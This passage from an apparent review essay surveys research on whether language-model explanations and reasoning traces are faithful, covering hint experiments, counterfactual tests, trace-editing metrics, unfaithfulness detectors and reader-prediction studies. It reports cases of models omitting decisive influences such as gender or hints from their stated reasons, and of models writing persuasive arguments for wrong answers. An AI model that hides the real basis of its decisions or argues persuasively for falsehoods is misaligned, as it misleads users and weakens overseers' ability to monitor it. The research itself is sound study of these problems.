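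According to Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi's *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this test to reasoning models and found that they mentioned the hint at low rates. *Lie to Me* (2026), a newer replication on 12 open-weight models, found higher rates. Among 10,276 responses that a hint had influenced, 69.7% acknowledged it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The related model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 74.8%.

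These percentages depend on how acknowledgment of a hint is judged. *Lie to Me* used a Claude Sonnet model as its main judge and a two-stage pipeline as a check. GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% with the Sonnet judge and 94.7% with the pipeline, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% with the Sonnet judge and 71.9% with the pipeline. Since changing the judge can move a model's score by nearly ten points in either direction, small differences between models or between papers don't mean much.

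Chance is a bigger problem. Angdembay and colleagues ran their own hint experiment on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They repeated maths problems that a model had got wrong, adding a hint that gave the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the traces in which the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. In one case, Llama had first answered E, but after the hint it produced a coherent derivation of B that looked just like real problem-solving.

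Then they gave the model the same problems again without the hint, and it solved 59% of them in a single rerun. The model could often have reached the correct answer unaided, so in many cases the hint may have had little to do with the switch. Researchers who compare one run with a hint to one run without it will therefore label some traces unfaithful for omitting a hint that made no difference. So Angdembay and colleagues claim only that the sampled answer changed and the trace didn't mention the hint.

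Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the biasing feature, and that we shouldn't expect it to report a feature it doesn't recognise. This is a fair objection to calling the model dishonest, but a weaker one to calling its explanation unfaithful. If the postcode decided a loan application, a letter that cites income gives the wrong reason, whether or not the model could recognise the postcode's influence.

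### Comparing what models cite with what moves them

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test the influence of facts already in a question, whereas hint experiments add a single factor to it. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

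To turn this into a general test, they use a second language model to list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculate two numbers for every concept:

- The causal effect is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. The unit is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.
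- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between how strongly a concept affects the model's output and how often the model cites that concept in its explanations. It is high if the model often cites the concepts that affect its output and rarely cites the others.

They collect 50 responses to each version of a question, which leaves a lot of noise, and many questions contain only a few concepts. So they use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects in a dataset together. It assumes that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size across questions, although the direction may vary. For example, if gender matters in most hiring questions, the estimate for a question with little data moves towards an effect of similar size. A similar model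 then pools the correlations. The table shows the results with 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

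GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, scored highest on both tasks, but each task had only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be different. The safer conclusion is that the explanations gave some information about what influenced the models' answers but were far from complete.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One bias question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both frequently picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. So the mention of wealth was part of why the models had declined to choose, and their explanations omitted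 this. Matton and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. That is plausible, but their experiment shows only that the wealth information had an effect, not why.

The same question shows that the score can be high even when explanations rarely mention a large influence. For GPT-3.5, the causal effects of the men's tasks, the event and their wealth were 0.37, 0.04 and 0.28. The explanations cited the tasks every time and each of the other two 2% of the time. The correlation across the three concepts is about 0.7, even though the explanations almost never cited wealth, the second-largest influence, because they always cited the largest and rarely the smallest. A user who saw only the score might conclude that the explanations were fairly reliable.

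The medical questions came from licensing exams, and the edits to them only removed information. In one question, a 19-year-old cheerleader collapses at practice and refuses food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

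### Editing the trace

Angdembay and colleagues cite work by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) showing that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention it. In a loan decision, for example, the postcode might lead the model to describe an ordinary debt ratio as alarming, and that description might then lead to the refusal, even though the trace doesn't mention the postcode. Whether the model uses its trace is therefore a separate question from whether the trace mentions everything that mattered.

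Lanham and colleagues (2023) designed four tests of whether the model uses the trace, which *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) summarises:

- Early answering cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once.
- Adding a mistake puts an error into one step and has the model regenerate the rest.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the trace and has the model regenerate the rest.
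- Filler tokens replace the whole trace with meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots.

If the model gives the same answer when its reasoning trace is cut short, altered to include a mistake or replaced with filler tokens, its answer apparently didn't depend on the trace. Paraphrasing preserves the trace's meaning, so a changed answer suggests that the model relied on the particular wording.

But a model may be able to answer an easy question without its trace. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that these tests assume the model needs the trace to answer correctly, although traces improved accuracy only marginally in Lanham and colleagues' own experiments. A loan model that can compare debt with income without writing a trace will refuse the same applicants when its trace is cut short, even if the full trace describes that comparison accurately. Likewise, a model whose answer stays the same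 after a mistake is inserted into its trace may have corrected the mistake.

*CASE* (2026) adds a test called the controlled direct effect, which suits the loan case better. The test holds the trace fixed, changes the instruction and checks whether the answer changes. If changing the postcode changed the decision while the trace stayed the same, the postcode would be affecting the decision other than through the trace.

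Studies disagree about how reliable the older tests are. *CASE* relies on early answering and filler tokens because a study by Zaman and Srivastava rated them among the most reliable. But early answering did badly in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which compares tests with human labels. It measures agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On logic questions, early answering scored between −0.15 and 0.13 across four models. Adding mistakes scored 0.06 to 0.30, which is better but still weak. Angdembay and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava as finding that prominent metrics often fail to beat random baselines, so even tests rated among the most reliable may not be very reliable.

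### Tests against labelled traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* is unusual because people labelled its individual traces as faithful or unfaithful, so researchers can test detectors against the labels. Angdembay and colleagues used 1,304 of its labelled traces, from four models, and found that the labels were closely related to whether the answer was right. Of 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 69% led to a wrong answer.

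This let a detector score well without detecting unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A "detector" that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70. Of the methods they tested on the same 633 traces, the only one that did better was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate how unfaithful each trace was.

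| Detector | All traces | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Removing steps, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The step-removal metric deletes each step in turn and averages how much the probability of the final answer changes. A large change is supposed to indicate a faithful trace, but the metric's score of 0.35 is worse than chance, so the changes tended to be larger for unfaithful traces. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a justification built around a fixed answer no longer supports it. On this reading, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the written steps, not whether those steps are the real reasoning.

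When the answer was wrong, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance, though the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Even the judge did noticeably worse on these answers. This matters for anyone who wants to use traces to catch a model's errors, because the detectors were weakest when the model was wrong.

The strength of these results depends on the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* raises the same doubt about human evaluation of traces. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and that this may account for part of the 69%. The judge's lead is also open to question, because the judge read the same text as the annotators and may have reacted to the same surface signs of bad reasoning.

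The hint experiment provides a partial check, because its labels come from an intervention rather than from annotators. The step-removal metric again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. But this evidence is not fully independent, because the traces that counted as genuine came from problems the model had solved without help, where it could most easily reach the answer without a given step.

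Researchers who want more labelled data often create it by telling a model to justify a given answer. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether such traces are a good substitute for human-labelled ones, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In all seven models they tried, probes distinguished the instructed justifications from genuine solutions better than chance, though performance varied between models. In two of the models, they also tried these probes on human-labelled traces, where the probes did not do statistically better than chance. Probes trained on Llama's hint traces did transfer to its labelled wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62, but probes trained on Qwen's maths hint traces did not transfer. A detector can therefore work on artificial examples but fail on unfaithfulness that occurs without instructions.

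### Detectors under changed conditions

Detectors may also fail when the kind of trace changes. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) produced 14,996 traces from 750 questions by paraphrasing, translating, reordering steps, changing hints and so on. They trained six detectors, including a new one also called SIFT, and tested them on traces unlike those used to train them.

All the detectors performed worse on unfamiliar traces. A detector based on edits to the trace had an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar traces, 0.61 on a new type of question and 0.57 in a new language. Another, based on the stability of the model's attention patterns, fell from 0.77 to about chance (0.48) in a new language. SIFT, which tracks internal activations through the trace, had a lower AUROC on familiar traces, 0.75, but fell only to 0.65.

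They also measured how often a detector changed its verdict after an edit that should have left faithfulness unchanged, such as a paraphrase. The five existing detectors did so in 25% to 31% of cases and SIFT in 10%. They then retrained each detector with different random seeds, which set the arbitrary starting values and data order in training, and measured how much of the disagreement arose from retraining alone. Their main conclusion is that over 80% of the instability is this random variation, but their figures support that only for the attention-based detector, at 82%. For the other five the share was between 27% and 30%, so most of their instability came from the edits to the traces.

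SIFT gave no verdict on 51% of traces, and averaging four training runs of an existing detector nearly matched SIFT's combined score for stability and sensitivity (0.71 against 0.72). Mohammad and colleagues report that three of their five preregistered hypotheses failed. They also note that an edit, such as translating the question, may keep the label and still change how the model computes its answer. Averaging several training runs is still sensible and takes little compute, but it won't fix a detector that has learned the wrong signal.

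### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank raise the more basic objection that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree.

Mohammad and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. Suppose one model uses its trace to produce the answer and another does not, but both respond identically to every edit in some set of tests. Any detector that sees only those responses must classify both models the same way, because it receives the same input for each. This result applies only to a given set of edits. A new kind of edit might distinguish the two models, and so might their internal activations.

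To compare the tests, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For LLaMA 2-7b on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% under the biasing-feature test to 65% under a test that inserts words into the input. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, passed the biasing-feature and paraphrasing tests 100% of the time and the early-answering, filler-token and added-mistake tests 0% of the time. Its scores split this way because it hardly reacted to edits, and some tests count that as faithful while others count it as unfaithful.

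Parcalabescu and Frank take this spread as support for their view. But Shanklin and colleagues' account suggests that the scores may differ because the tests check different claims. The biasing-feature test checks whether the trace omits an influence, and the filler-token test checks whether the model needs the trace. A model could do badly on one and well on the other without either test being wrong. Given the spread, nobody should treat the scores as interchangeable, but some of them may still be evidence about faithfulness.

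Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, is meant to get closer to the model's workings. It uses Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to estimate how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. Similar patterns give a score near 1. For the letter about low income, the postcode would contribute a lot to the refusal and perhaps little to the wording of the letter, so the score would be low. However, the postcode could also influence which false reason the model gave, in which case the patterns would match and the letter would score well without mentioning the postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, and they don't claim that a high score proves an explanation is faithful.

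Others deliberately use self-consistency to test faithfulness. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ask a model for an explanation that they can check against its behaviour. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant who has a biology degree. They ask it for a small edit to the résumé that would make it accept the applicant, and it changes the degree to computer science. They submit the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the result. The model accepts the applicant, so they count the explanation as faithful.

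They ran the same kind of check on lists of important words. If a list is faithful, the model should no longer be able to classify the text once those words are blacked out. The results depended on the model, the task and the form of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2's most faithful explanations were edits like the one to the résumé, Mistral's were lists of important words, and Falcon 40B's were texts in which the model itself had blacked out the relevant words. They conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general.

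The objection has less force here than it does for traces. The edited résumé implies that the model would accept the applicant with the other degree, and submitting it tests that claim about behaviour directly. Like resubmitting a loan application under a new postcode, this test doesn't show how the model uses what changed. An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision doesn't need that information, but a regulator who suspects that the model uses the postcode as a sign of ethnicity does. So Parcalabescu and Frank are right that these tests don't establish how a model reasons, but the tests are still good evidence about explanations that are meant only to predict what the model would do.

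### Randomness, wording and unnatural inputs

Perturbation tests can go wrong even as tests of behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that they depend on three assumptions that don't hold for language models. The first is that the same model gives the same output for the same input. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma can change its answer. The third is that each part of the input contributes separately, so deleting a part reveals its importance. But language models can fill gaps from general knowledge, and some still classify the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment.

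Randomness is the easiest of these to deal with because researchers can repeat the test, but many don't repeat it enough. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran their collection of tests three times on the same 100 examples, the existing tests gave widely varying results because the models wrote new explanations each time. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and reported uncertainty intervals, which were still wide.

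Because models are sensitive to wording, these tests need a control. A bank that wanted to test its loan model could submit an application many times with each postcode, and again with changes that should make no difference, such as a new layout. If the layout changed the refusal rate as much as the postcode did, the test would provide little evidence about the postcode. Madsen and colleagues vary the wording of their requests for self-explanations and consider even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations a serious problem, because ordinary users won't try several. But they treat failures as less informative than passes about what a model can do, because a model that fails a check might have passed with another wording or another sample.

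Unnatural inputs are harder to avoid. Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may react to the strangeness or refuse to answer. Madsen and colleagues replace words with a visible "[REDACTED]" and tell the model to expect it, which barely affected accuracy on unedited texts. Rewriting the input, as Matton and colleagues do, gives more natural text but relies on a second model that sometimes makes errors. Rewriting also can't always change one thing at a time. For example, a new postcode implies different house prices and incomes as well as different neighbours, so Agarwal and colleagues matched neighbourhoods by income in their mortgage experiment.

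## Studies of what readers learn from an explanation

Perturbation tests check an explanation against the model, usually without involving readers. Studies that involve readers may measure their opinions of an explanation, their understanding of the text, or their ability to predict the model. The results of these studies can seem to conflict when the studies measured different things.

### Ratings, comprehension and prediction

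A researcher could ask the applicant who received the false letter about low income to rate how clear and helpful it is, and the applicant might give it five out of five. If asked which reason the letter gives, the applicant would answer "income", which shows comprehension of the text. If asked what the model would do with the same finances and an address across town, the applicant would wrongly predict another refusal.

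Only the question about the other address tests whether the applicant learned something true about the model, so only that question is relevant to simulatability. Researchers ask such questions in two main ways. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

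In forward simulation, an explanation of the same input can reveal the output that the reader is supposed to predict. For example, "Your income is too low" reveals a refusal, whether or not income affected the decision. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some cases and asking about others, as Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire did. Counterfactual simulation also avoids it, because the reader predicts an output that the explanation wasn't written for.

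Both kinds need a comparison without the explanation, because someone who knows that banks turn down people with large debts can predict many refusals unaided. The simulatability gain is readers' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

A large gain normally requires an explanation that is faithful, at least about the model's behaviour, and a reader who understands it. When there is no gain, the explanation may be unfaithful, the reader may not have understood it, or the reader may have known enough already. An applicant would predict badly from accurate importance scores for 900 tokens, which are too many to make sense of, and also from the false letter, even if they understood it perfectly. A study could separate these cases by adding a comprehension question or by giving the same explanation to a more capable reader. If readers can restate the explanation correctly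 but still predict badly, the explanation is more likely to be the problem than their understanding of it.

### How much self-explanations help AI predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, is a large counterfactual simulation study in which other AI models act as the reader. Mayne and colleagues ran it partly because the usual hint experiments need models that are swayed by hints, and they report that the newest models rarely are. Anthropic stopped using such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

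The study tested 18 models, from Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made and explained yes-or-no decisions on cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. For the altered inputs, the study used other cases from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This kept the inputs realistic, whereas edits by a language model can produce patients whose symptoms don't fit together. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset.

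Five other models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A predictor saw the original case, the model's decision and the altered case, and predicted the decision on the altered case. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results over the predictors and calculated a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

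Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The absolute gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. Errors fall from 30 in every 100 predictions to 21, so the explanations have removed 30% of them. This is a net figure, because an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 4B both had an absolute gain of 7.4 points, but the normalised gain was 28% for Claude and 24% for Qwen. Claude's was higher because the predictors had less room to improve. They already predicted Claude correctly 74% of the time, compared with 69% for Qwen.

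All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or from 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. Even for the model they predicted best, the predictors were still wrong more than one time in six when given the explanation.

| Model family | Models, smallest to largest | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
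| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

The gain rises with each increase in model size for Qwen 3. The paper also describes an upward trend for Gemma 3, but the whole rise occurs between the 1B and 4B models. The commercial families show no clear trend. So very small models explain themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size there is little sign that larger models do better. Letting a model reason for longer before answering also made little difference.

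Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. To measure this effect, the researchers ran two of the models many times and calculated the normalised gain of an ideal predictor that always knew the most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real predictors reached about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

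The normalised gain also varied widely by task. It was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from each of the four Gemma models made the predictors worse. Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4% (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%).

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and 15% for the smallest. These failures weren't mainly about protected characteristics. When the task was to predict someone's income, changes in education and occupation made them more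 likely, but changes in sex or race did not.

### Where the gain comes from

A gain doesn't prove that the explanation contains anything only the model could know. To test for that, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the three best models in each family, the normalised gain averaged between 30.2% and 35.9% with their own explanations, depending on the family, and between 28.0% and 33.2% with the substitutes.

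The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned could therefore have come from another competent model's explanation. If two models refuse the same loan and both give a lot of weight to debt, either one's explanation will help predict the other's decisions.

When the model's decision stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The paper counts this reduction as a benefit of the explanations, and it does make the predictions more accurate, but an unfaithful explanation could have the same effect. Suppose a researcher changes the refused applicant's job title. A reader of the false letter about income will expect another refusal and be right, because the job title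 doesn't matter and neither the income nor the postcode has changed. The false letter fails only when the researcher changes one of the factors it is wrong about. A positive gain is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears, especially if many of the altered inputs leave the decision unchanged.

Even the small advantage of a model's own explanations is a problem for the argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024), which implies that there should be none. Sarkar takes explaining an output to mean reporting something about how it was produced, such as the parameters or internal activations involved. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts another text, with no record of the earlier computation. Sarkar concludes that this text cannot reflect that computation, even in distorted form, and that asking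 for the answer and the explanation in one prompt changes nothing. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

His main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

This is a good reason not to treat a self-explanation as a report based on access to the model's internal process. But the claim of impossibility goes too far, because a description can be accurate without that access. Someone who has worked beside an underwriter for years, for example, can say what gets an application refused. A language model's explanation is also connected to its decision, since the same parameters produce both. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who rely on Sarkar's argument, conclude only that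 genuine introspection is unlikely.

The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. A reasoning model might get it by rereading its own trace, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage, though the smallest, at 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models may have some real ability to introspect, or may have picked up general facts about their own tendencies during training. In the second case, Sarkar could still be correct about any single decision, because the explanation would describe what the model usually does rather than what it did this time. Prediction tests can't settle this because they measure behaviour, and his argument is about mechanism.

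Sarkar wants chatbots that are asked for an explanation to say that they cannot explain their own behaviour, and then give arguments for and against the answer. The arguments sound useful, but a warning that the explanation may be wrong would fit the later evidence better than a statement that it is not an explanation.

### From AI predictors to human readers

The predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were all AI models, so its results may not extend to people. AI predictors read every word, and they were trained on much the same kind of text as the models they were predicting. People may not share their tendency to predict too many changes, in which case explanations would have less to correct.

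The size of the gain also depended heavily on which model was predicting. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which predicted best without explanations, gained about 5 points from them, while the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12. Nobody knows which of these predictors a bank customer would resemble. The predictors agreed much more closely on how the 18 models ranked, so the rankings are probably more reliable than the sizes of the gains.

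In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked both people and AI judges to predict a model's answers. They used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, and altered them in several ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The human study used GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. Participants read about a "robot" that had answered the original question. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer to the altered version, not to give their own.

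People, like the AI judges, predicted more accurately with the explanations. Their written notes on how they reached each prediction provide some evidence that they were using the explanations and not just guessing better. The direction of the effect therefore seems to be the same for human readers, at least for one older model and one kind of question.

Explanations raised the AI judges' accuracy substantially, by about 0.30 for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of this gain may come from judges answering more often rather than predicting better. The judges were allowed not to guess, and Hong and Roth may have counted those cases as misses. That could explain why the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405 on one type of altered question, which is worse than tossing a coin.

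They also compared reasoning traces with explanations written after the answer, and the later explanations were very slightly more useful to both judges. This is a little surprising, since only the trace can influence the answer. For predicting behaviour, including the right considerations apparently matters more than whether the model used the text to reach its answer.

### Following a reasoning trace

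People did far worse when asked to work out how the sentences of a trace depend on one another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 32B had written for 15 primary-school maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it depended on the removed one. They turned off random sampling so that chance could not explain a change.

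Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions based on these results. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants saw what the target would change into and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would cause that change. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was correct only about 40% of the time.

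In one question that shows why the task is so hard, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts to plan what to work out first. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious choice, but removing it doesn't change the target, presumably because the model can still get the 60 metres from the question.

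Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take traces at face value, because the story they see in the text differs from how the model uses it. Their evidence is strong for dependencies between sentences, but weaker on whether traces are useful explanations. A sentence like "Let me break this down" probably affects how the model phrases its next few sentences, but it need not affect the answer. The models solved all 15 problems, and the participants never had to predict an answer. A trace also doesn't specify which of its sentences led to which, so a reader who guesses wrong hasn't necessarily believed anything false in the trace.

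Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). The score for Qwen was below chance, which suggests that some of the wrong options in its traces looked better than the right one. Because the study used only two models and easy maths, it is hard to know what a typical score would be.

This fits the gains in the simulation studies. A reader may learn from a trace that a model gives a lot of weight to debt, and correctly predict its next decision, without knowing which sentences in the trace caused which others.

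### Experts' and laypeople's ratings

Ratings are much easier to collect than predictions, but higher ratings can go with lower accuracy. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers to users' questions about a loan model and a diabetes model. Some answers came from fixed templates, and others came from an OpenAI language model that was given the correct explanation data and told not to add anything. The language model was describing a different model's prediction, so its answers weren't self-explanations.

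| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and laypeople both found the language model's answers more plausible and more useful than the template's. Experts also rated them less correct, while laypeople saw no significant difference in correctness. The gap was widest for answers based on SHAP values, where the experts' average rating for correctness was 4.55 for the template and 2.35 for the language model. The language model had sometimes confused factors in the applicant's favor with factors against. Laypeople also rated its SHAP answers lower for correctness, though not significantly, and still preferred them to the template's.

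For the usefulness item, raters judged whether an explanation "helps you better understand the AI's decision". Agreement doesn't show that a rater understood the decision, because someone who has misunderstood it can sincerely agree that the explanation helped. The study had no prediction task that would have revealed such mistakes.

The correctness ratings are unreliable. Feustel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For correctness, it was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though they used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. So the experts gave the language model lower ratings on average but didn't agree on which answers deserved them. Experts agreed more about the SHAP answers, with an alpha of 0.30. That is still low, but it makes the finding about those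 answers the most believable.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

If readers can't easily tell a correct explanation from one that is only fluent, a persuasive argument might make them accept a wrong answer. Three studies tested this by having a language model argue for answers the researchers knew were wrong.

In an early study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 common-sense questions and picked the most tempting wrong answer to each. Three people rated how convincing that answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading a model's explanation supporting it. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

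Scores rose by far the most with GPT-4's explanations, but the different starting scores make it doubtful that GPT-4 is the most persuasive model. Raters gave the first score before seeing any explanation, so it should have been about the same for all three models. The group that read GPT-4's explanations started much lower, which left it more room to rise, and it still finished below the other two groups. The study shows that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, but it is poor evidence about which model does this best.

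In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied correct answers as well as incorrect ones. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 100 common-sense questions, which came from one dataset about social situations and one about general knowledge. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

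| Change in average rating | Correct answer, social | Correct answer, general | Wrong answer, social | Wrong answer, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Argument against it | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguing for an answer raised its rating by almost half a point if it was wrong and lowered its rating if it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that correct answers were rated lower because arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. Both effects reduced correct answers' lead over wrong ones. On the social questions, the lead fell from 1.76 points with no arguments to 1.03 with an argument for each answer, and on general knowledge it fell from 1.94 to 1.05. The arguments contained no new evidence about the questions, and they made readers worse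 at telling correct answers from wrong ones in an area where most adults are competent.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, measured trust on harder material. They showed 205 participants 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what the rating was mainly based on. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not significant.

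That comparison makes people look more gullible than they were. Someone who notices that an answer is wrong will probably credit their own knowledge for the rating, which excludes the case, so the remaining cases are largely those where participants couldn't tell. Across all cases, participants trusted correct answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. When they relied on what they already knew, trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

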